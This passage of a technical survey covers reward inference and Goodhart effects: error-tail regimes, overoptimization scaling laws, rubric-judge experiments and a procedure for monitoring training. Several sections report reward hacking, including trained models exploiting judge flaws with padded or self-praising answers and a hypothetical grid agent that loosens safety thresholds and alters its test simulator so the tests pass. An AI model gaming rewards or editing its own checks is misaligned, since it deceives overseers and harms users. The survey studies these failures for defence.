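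Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same kind of assumption but relax the coverage requirement. They pool data from many people with different rewards in one environment, such as commuters on the same rail network. If a few shared patterns explain everyone's choices, one person's behaviour can fill gaps in another's data, so no single person has to visit every state. Their guarantee covers an exact version of the method, but the experiments use a faster approximation.

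Demonstrations under several dynamics can remove some of the ambiguity directly. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration from a fixed list. The learner first rotates through the list, then picks the dynamics that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty about the reward.

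Their bound on the loss under new dynamics has two terms. The first is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The second comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour under any of the listed dynamics, so more demonstrations under those dynamics cannot reduce it. The guarantee assumes a finite environment, a reward that is linear in known features, and an expert who acts optimally apart from randomness at a known temperature. The loss includes the expert's bonus for randomness.

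The experiments show how much the variety of dynamics matters. Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations in random 20-state problems, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics.

| Method | Worst loss, evenly varied training dynamics | Worst loss, unevenly varied training dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inferred under one set of dynamics | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 0.151 | 0.200 |
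| Reward inferred under all dynamics in rotation | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward inferred under actively chosen dynamics | 0.029 | 0.136 |

A reward inferred from a single environment did worse than copying the expert, even though transfer is the usual reason for inferring a reward. Actively choosing the dynamics for each demonstration helped most when the training dynamics varied unevenly, because a fixed rotation wastes many demonstrations on dynamics that add little information.

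The main guarantees in all three papers assume that the human model is correct, so they bound the loss from limited data and coverage. Villin and colleagues also extend theirs to an expert who deviates from the model, which adds a loss proportional to the expert's suboptimality. In their setting, that suboptimality equals the temperature times the KL divergence between the expert's actual and assumed behaviour, summed over the steps. As the KL divergence shrinks, the added loss therefore falls in proportion to it, faster than the square root in the combined bound above. A wrong temperature counts as a deviation here, because the bonus for randomness fixes the scale of the reward.

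## Predicting whether more optimization will help or harm

The regret bounds limit how much a policy can lose, but someone partway through optimizing an inferred reward needs to know whether raising it further will raise or lower the true reward. The answer depends on how the errors relate to the true reward among the highest-scoring candidates.

### The winner's error

Suppose 10 responses have the same true reward, and the inferred reward adds an independent standard normal error to each. The response with the highest inferred reward has the largest error, which averages 1.54. With 100 responses the largest error averages 2.51, and with 1,000 it averages 3.24. The errors average zero over all the responses, but anyone who picks the top-scoring response should expect its true reward to be lower than its inferred reward. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. *Robustness to fundamental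 uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) combines it with Goodhart's law under the name "Goodhart's curse".

The curse costs nothing in this example, because all the responses are equally good. To see what selection does to true reward, let the true rewards vary as well. Write $\hat R = R + Z$, where the true reward $R$ and the error $Z$ are independent, normal and centered on zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \hat R] = \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(R)+\text{Var}(Z)}\,\hat R.$$

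True reward therefore rises by a fixed share of the gain in inferred reward. If the true reward and the error both have variance 1, the share is one half. Best-of-100 then raises the inferred reward by 3.55 and the true reward by 1.77, and best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.58 and 2.29. If the error has nine times the variance of the true reward, the share is a tenth, but stronger selection still never lowers the true reward.

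When the true reward and the error have equal variances, the correlation between inferred and true reward falls from 0.71 among all candidates to 0.30 among the top 1%, because the top 1% have similar inferred rewards. Even within that group, true reward rises on average by half a unit for each unit of inferred reward. A weak correlation among the best-scoring responses therefore doesn't prove that optimization has stopped working.

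The formula changes if the errors depend on the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study normal rewards and errors with any covariance, for which the share becomes

$$\frac{\text{Var}(R)+\text{Cov}(R,Z)}{\text{Var}(R)+\text{Var}(Z)+2\,\text{Cov}(R,Z)}.$$

They assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which keeps the share positive. Without that assumption, the share can be negative. For example, if the true reward has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each unit of inferred gain lowers the true reward by 0.25, so optimization does harm from the first step. This case is easy to detect because the true and inferred rewards are already negatively correlated on ordinary behaviour.

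### When a rare response scores highest

Errors are harder to detect when the inferred reward works well on ordinary behaviour but fails on something rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses to a prompt.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
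| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The inferred reward mixes the true reward with a spurious feature that C has a lot of. Under the reference policy, the correlation between the true and inferred rewards is still 0.88. Optimizing with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ makes each response's probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat R/\lambda)$. Gans calculates the true reward at the two extremes, and the same formula gives the values between them.

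| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Inferred reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Limit as $\lambda \to 0$ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

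A's inferred reward is 0.14 higher than B's, and C's is only 0.02 higher than A's. Moderate optimization replaces B with A but is too weak for the smaller gap to matter much. Stronger optimization then replaces A with C. True reward peaks at about 0.862 when $\lambda$ is near 0.035, and it drops below its starting value once $\lambda$ is below about 0.008.

Differentiating the average true reward with respect to $1/\lambda$ gives a general test for the next step:

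$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[R]}{d(1/\lambda)} = \text{Cov}_\lambda(R,\hat R).$$

Slightly weakening the penalty raises true reward if the inferred and true rewards have a positive covariance under the *current* policy, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. In the example, the covariance starts positive and reaches zero where true reward peaks. By $\lambda = 0.01$, the policy gives almost only A and C, and the correlation between the two rewards is nearly −1.

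The test requires some true rewards, for example from careful human judgements of the current policy's responses. With many prompts, one should compute the covariance within each prompt and then average across prompts. The result applies only to a small optimization step, since a response too rare to appear in the sample may dominate after more optimization.

### Errors with heavy tails

In that example, the error is largest on the worst response. True reward can also peak and then fall when errors are independent of it, if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on the tails of the distributions of error and true reward, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values shrinks.

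Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors are exponentially distributed with an average of 0.1. We keep only the candidates with an inferred reward above a cutoff $m$ of at least 1. A candidate with true reward $r$ is kept if its error exceeds $m-r$, which has probability $e^{-10(m-r)}$. Raising the cutoff shrinks this probability by the same factor for every $r$, so the mix of true rewards among the kept candidates does not change. Stricter selection therefore neither raises nor lowers the average true reward, which is 0.90 among both the top 10% of candidates and the top 0.001%.

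If the errors follow a power law, which has heavier tails, the average true reward among the survivors eventually falls as the cutoff rises. Suppose the true rewards are the same as before, but an error exceeds $x$ with probability $(0.1/x)^3$ for every $x$ above 0.1. The correlation between true and inferred reward is 0.96. For any cutoff $m$ of at least 1.1, the survivors' average true reward is exactly $m/(2m-1)$.

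| Cutoff $m$ | Share of candidates kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1.07 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.56 |

At a cutoff of 1.5, the best possible candidate needs an error of at least 0.5 to pass, and the worst needs at least 1.5, which is 27 times less likely. At a cutoff of 5, they need errors of at least 4 and 5, and the larger error is about half as likely as the smaller. As the cutoff rises further, the two candidates become equally likely to pass, so selection favors only large errors and the average true reward of those that pass returns to 0.5.

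The exponential distribution separates these cases. A higher inferred reward never implies a lower expected true reward if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, which is true of normal and exponential errors but not of power-law errors.

The tail of the true reward matters as well. If the true reward and the errors both follow power laws and the errors have the thinner tail, the correlation between inferred and true reward among top candidates approaches 1, so the inferred reward becomes *more* reliable under strong selection. If the errors have the thicker tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, though this may happen very late. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical examples, it turned negative only when selection kept about one candidate in four million.

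El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection, which is to keep at least a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the candidates when the correlation is $\rho$. That is about half of them at $\rho = 0.9$ and 14% at $\rho = 0.99$. The limit looks too cautious even for the power-law example above, where it would be 30%, although true reward keeps rising until only about 8% of candidates are kept. For independent normal errors, no limit is needed. Correlation alone is not enough to choose a stopping point, because it gives so little information about the tails.

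However heavy the tails, independent errors cannot make the optimized policy worse than the reference policy in a one-step problem. Let $w(\hat R)$ be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. For best-of-$n$, a cutoff or a KL penalty, $w$ never decreases as $\hat R$ rises. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R] &= \text{Cov}\big(R,\,w(R+Z)\big) \\
&= \text{Cov}\big(R,\,h(R)\big) \ge 0, \qquad h(r)=\mathbb{E}[w(r+Z)].
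\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses independence and cannot be negative because $h$ never decreases. The optimized policy can therefore do worse than the reference policy only if errors tend to be larger, or are more often extreme, where the true reward is low.

### Errors tied to low true reward

When errors do have this pattern, the damage may have no limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of true reward. Only its tail changes, becoming slightly heavier as the true reward gets worse. Stricter selection then favours candidates with the heaviest-tailed errors, and the average true reward of the selected candidates falls towards minus infinity. Checking the error's average and variance at each level of true reward would not reveal the problem.

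Errors with lighter tails are safer when they are independent of the true reward, but they can be more harmful when they depend on it. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true rewards are positive with an average of 1, and large errors occur almost only when the true reward is near zero. The smallest possible error is $\eta$, and the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks like $(\eta/x)^{b-1}$, so a larger $b$ gives a lighter tail. Under strong selection, the average true reward approaches $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $m$ is again the cutoff. With $\eta = 1$ and a cutoff of 100, it is about 0.0001 when $b = 3$ and about 0.00000001 when $b = 5$.

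Such errors can arise from a wrong model of a person. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The inferred reward underestimated this tendency. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, true and inferred reward had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest inferred reward, 61,099, had a true reward of only 986, while the highest true reward of any version was 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer it to illustrate the risk, not as evidence about real recommenders.

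Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possibilities into four regimes, according to what happens as selection becomes ever stricter.

| Regime | Average true reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Approaches its maximum, and the correlation among top candidates stays positive | Power-law true rewards, errors with thinner tails |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, although the correlation falls to zero | Independent normal errors |
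| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Exponential errors, true reward between 0 and 1 |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Large errors only where true reward is near zero |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more loosely, for any case in which the correlation among top candidates turns negative, so they count independent power-law errors as strong. Under the later definition that case is weak, because true reward falls back only to its starting average. An inferred reward being in the "strong" regime therefore implies an outcome worse than not optimizing only under the later definition.

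Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers need a principled limit on optimization because the strong regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The claim about the breaking point has good support, since the tail of the error can't be seen in a sample of ordinary size. The claim about the default is less secure, because the theorems show which regime follows from which errors but not how common each kind of error is.

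### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The tails of the error distribution show how large the errors are, but not what causes them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, each requiring different evidence.

| Kind | Why the inferred reward fails | Effect of more optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score is partly luck | True reward rises by less than the inferred reward, or returns to its average if the errors have heavy tails |
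| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at unusual values | True reward can fall far below its starting point |
| Causal | The score rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it | The feature increases and quality does not |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims manipulates the score | Past data may give no guide |

Picking basketball players by height alone is an example of the regressional kind from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which describes it as the easiest kind to correct, using Bayes' rule. The correction shrinks each score according to its reliability. Suppose true rewards have a variance of 1. One response has an inferred reward of 3 with an error variance of 4, and another has an inferred reward of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected true rewards are 0.6 and 1.2, so the second is the better choice. If all scores are equally reliable, shrinking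 them leaves the ranking unchanged and only makes the forecast more realistic.

Gans's three-response example is an extremal case. Responses A and B make up 98% of ordinary output, and the inferred reward ranks them correctly, so testing it on held-out data would mostly miss the problem. Testing it on output from a strongly optimized policy would reveal the problem.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the causal kind with answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. They expect this to look much like the regressional kind in their experiments. However, the effect depends on the optimization method. Best-of-$n$ chooses among answers that the reference policy wrote, where longer answers still tend to be more informative, while reinforcement learning can teach a model to write longer answers that contain no more information.

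*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related mistake. People may prefer a state only because it is likely to lead to what they want. A standard learning method then infers a reward that mixes what people want with what helps them get it. For instance, someone who values money for what it buys might seem to value money itself, and an agent trained on that reward would hoard it. In the paper's central example, a slight mix is enough for the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward to get a true reward of −1, which the paper calls severe misalignment.

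The adversarial kind involves another agent's choices. In colonial Hanoi, the government paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Before the bounty, a tail was good evidence of a dead rat. Gao and colleagues considered the models in their 2022 experiments too weak for this kind of manipulation, and warned that their fitted curves might not hold for more capable ones.

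### Rewards that omit something people value

Omitting a feature from the inferred reward causes a more predictable failure than a random error does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes, all of which a person values. Limited resources force trade-offs among them. The inferred reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps increasing that reward.

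If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the inferred reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to improve an attribute the inferred reward includes, and score higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below zero. The reward counts only the first two, which the agent raises together while the other two fall together.

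| State | Inferred reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The loss is small here because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. The main theorem covers cases where they can fall much further. It assumes that for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Then for any incomplete reward and any level of utility, however low, full optimization brings utility to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that the guarantee of harm fails if any of these sets is not compact.

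Two attributes with a fixed total illustrate the condition. Suppose each is worth $-e^{-s}$ at level $s$, so each further unit gained adds less utility and each further unit lost removes more. Both start at 0, for a total utility of −2. Moving 3 units from the omitted attribute to the other lowers utility to about −20, and moving 10 units lowers it to about −22,000. If each attribute were worth $s$ instead, transfers wouldn't change total utility, so omitting one attribute would do no harm.

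The model also predicts when optimization helps at first. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained by raising it slightly, divided by the resources this uses. If the inferred reward includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, with the correct weights, and the agent wastes nothing, then small increases in that reward also increase true utility. In the recommender, the first two attributes start with seven times the sensitivity of the others. The turning point comes when all four attributes equal 5, where their sensitivities are the same.

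Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the reward as sensitivities change, or preventing the agent from affecting attributes the reward omits. They prove that combining the two can lead to the best possible state. The second is hard to apply because the designer may not know which attributes those are.

The theorem applies only when the reward completely omits something people care about, and a reward inferred from their choices will often give some weight to everything they care about. If the recommender's reward gave the last two attributes half their proper weight, full optimization would end with a utility of 19.0, out of a maximum of 20. Even a seventh of the proper weight would be enough to keep the final utility from falling below its starting value. The result is therefore most worrying for things that never varied in the data or that people had no chance to express a preference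 about.

### Fixed rewards and very capable optimizers

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a reward must contain for a very capable agent to optimize it safely. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and maximizes the inferred reward.

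Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. The first, $V_0$, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the person's wishes. In practice, such a policy is close to doing nothing, as when an untrained robot falls over and lies there. The second, $\bar V$, comes from fully optimizing the best reward that contains no information about what the person wants. They expect $\bar V$ to be much lower, because a highly capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world into something people would hate.

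They call a result catastrophic if its average true reward is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between the two baselines. To reach the threshold, the inferred reward must satisfy

$$I(R;\hat R) \ge \frac{1}{p}\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

Here $I(R;\hat R)$ is the mutual information, and the designer has to convey at least this many bits about the true reward. $\text{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. Each outcome has a highest probability with which an informed agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and $p$ is the largest of these averages. An agent whose reward contains less information than the formula requires will end below the threshold, and so below the do-nothing baseline.

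A simple case shows why $p$ appears. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest inferred reward. For this outcome to have a 50% chance of being safe, the inferred reward must contain about 2.3 bits of information about each group. Because the designer does not know which group will be attainable, the inferred reward must cover all 1,000, which takes about 2,300 bits, although the agent will need only the information about one group.

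With the same 1% and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which an ordinary data set of human comparisons can exceed. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for an agent that maintains software, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula gives the information needed to find *some* safe outcome, which is far less than a full description unless safe outcomes are astronomically rare. They may be that rare among raw streams of observations, since nearly all possible streams are noise. A short rule could exclude the noise, but the theorem doesn't account for such rules because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent.

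A second theorem relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes that share the same true reward. The bound has the same form, but $p$ now refers to whole groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ would still be tiny, because outcomes in the same group tend to be attainable in the same environments. This seems doubtful for broad groups such as "the power grid keeps running", which covers an enormous number of outcomes. A capable agent could achieve one of them in almost any environment.

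Their example of a software agent for a power grid is persuasive even without the large numbers. The designer rewards the agent for reducing outages and for good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not do either of these things. The designer can correct these two faults after seeing them, but the next agent may find others.

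Both theorems also assume that knowing what is attainable gives no information about what is good. They do not cover agents that keep learning what people want or that learn by imitating people's actions. They also do not establish how a trained model with fixed parameters will behave, since it may not be maximizing any reward.

Limited optimization can still help. Marklund and colleagues limit it by penalizing KL divergence from the best uninformed policies. They prove that however few bits the designer can convey, some combination of inferred reward and penalty weight gives a higher average true reward than $V_0$. The only condition is that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this result "Goldilocks' Law" because too little optimization gains nothing and too much is catastrophic.

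The covariance test makes this plausible. A few bits are enough to make the inferred reward slightly positively correlated with the true one across the starting policies, and optimizing the inferred reward gently enough then raises the true reward somewhat. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward and penalty exist. It does not identify them or show how large the gain is, and an already inferred reward may not be suitable.

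## Measuring the turning point in practice

Nobody can calculate the turning point in advance, because it depends on errors that don't show up in an ordinary sample of behaviour. Researchers find it by optimizing the inferred reward, scoring the resulting policies with a more trustworthy measure, and seeing where that second score peaks. Most experiments use a model in place of human judges for this scoring, because neighbouring policies differ so little that comparing them would take a huge number of human labels.

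### A large reward model in place of the human

Gao and colleagues established the standard design. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to score pairs of responses to the same prompt, and always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They set aside 10,000 of 100,000 such comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked that reward model's score alongside the gold score, which did not influence the optimization.

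Scoring with the gold model takes few enough resources that the researchers could run best-of-$n$ up to $n = 60{,}000$. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

The design measures error only relative to the gold model. Real labellers sometimes prefer something that only looks right. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model with the same weakness would give such behaviour a high score. The small models also had the same architecture as the gold model and may have made some of the same mistakes. If so, the experiment understates the damage from optimization.

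### Where the fitted curves peak

Let $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ be the distance from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning respectively. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve, and they differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it turn down sooner. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so its good fit there was a genuine prediction. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$ and probably fails close to the start.

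Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the turning point. For best-of-$n$, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so

$$d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

The constants in this table are made up for illustration.

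| | Best-of-$n$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.2$ | Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 2 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 (about best-of-147) | 55 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 16 | 403 |

Under both formulas, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. At half the peak distance, best-of-$n$ keeps 75% of the peak gain and reinforcement learning keeps 85%. At twice the peak distance, best-of-$n$ keeps 0% and reinforcement learning keeps 61%.

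The turning point for reinforcement learning is also hard to predict from a fit, because $\alpha/\beta$ appears in an exponent. If $\beta$ is 0.18 instead of 0.2, the KL divergence at the peak is 106 instead of 55. The same change moves the best-of-$n$ peak only from 4 to 4.9.

Gao and colleagues suspect that $\beta$ mostly reflects failures on unfamiliar responses. Independent normal errors could make gold reward rise more slowly but could not make it fall.

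### What moved the peak

Larger reward models had higher and later peaks. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same at every size and only $\beta$ shrank.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

The size of the policy hardly affected the turning point. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between inferred and gold reward was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

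In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the inferred reward at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty also made training settle closer to the reference policy, so its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons and $p$ the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Then no policy within KL divergence $K$ of the reference policy can gain more than

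$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The term in $K$ holds because a policy at KL divergence $K$ can raise the average of a normal variable by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however much information it uses. The term in $M$ holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the best of $m$ normal draws is on average at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, further optimization can't raise the ceiling. With $p = 1$, a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the ceiling by only 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

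Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$ up to 8,192. With the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained only 57%. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

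In this experiment, more data meant more prompts, and every response came from the reference policy. The theorem likewise assumes that someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about their rewards. Neither result shows how much labelling the optimized policy's own outputs could help.

### Direct alignment and sudden drops

Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, treating $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward of a response. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, showed that overoptimization still occurs. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants called IPO and SLiC. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged the models'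 summaries better than those in the data set.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, training often produced the best model a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest barely did so under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form they had found for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well, so these data are not enough to choose between the two. For a model of a given size, accuracy at predicting preferences had no clear relation to the win rate, so the usual training statistics would not have revealed the turning point.

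These curves are smooth, but true reward can also drop abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the capability of reinforcement learning agents and found such drops in some environments once agents passed a certain level. A curve fitted to weaker agents would not have predicted them.

### Rubrics and model judges

In many newer systems, a language model judges each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The rise and fall still occurs in several of these systems. A better judge can remove it from the rubric score, but that doesn't always mean the answers are better.

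In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, served as the gold judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the same answers to held-out questions. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o mini's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, every science answer reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

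Leaving a random half of the criteria out of the reward at each step reduced the fall in science from 21.5 points to 16.4 but had little effect on the height of the peak.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong training judge, using a panel of three frontier models from different developers as the reference.

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
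|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects, medical | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| The same, science | Rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaks at 0.293 at step 200, then loses a quarter of the gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

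With the strong judge, the rubric scores no longer showed a turning point during the run, but the answers still got worse in other ways. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but favoured the original model on 78.4% when it judged without one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and about 9% to correctness and things it should avoid.

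*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even earlier decline. Training on medical rubrics raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. In a repeat run, most of the fall came within the first 50 steps. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty helped only by limiting how much the model learned.

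The decline was smaller or absent outside medicine. Appropriateness scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. This variety fits the theory. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues derived in 2025: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

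The timing of the turning point also varies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for particular words. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged. The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and no exploitation appeared in the other two. Exploitation started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. The number of steps that was safe in one run is therefore a poor guide to how many will be safe in another.

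### Monitoring a real training run

No gold model exists for a real reward, but the two-score design still works with a substitute.

1. Before training, reserve a judge that the training will never use, along with a fixed set of test prompts. Human experts are the best choice. If the judge has to be a model, choose one from another developer and ask for an overall verdict as well as a rubric score.
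2. Edit some ordinary responses to make them better or worse, and see how the inferred reward changes.
3. At short intervals, especially early on, sample responses from the current policy and score them with both the inferred reward and the reserved judge.
4. Plot the two averages, and compute the covariance between the two scores within each prompt.
5. If the reserved judge's score stops rising or the covariance approaches zero, pause and collect new labels on the current policy's outputs, including the highest-scoring ones.
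6. Refit the reward to the old and new labels, go back to the best checkpoint and continue from step 3.

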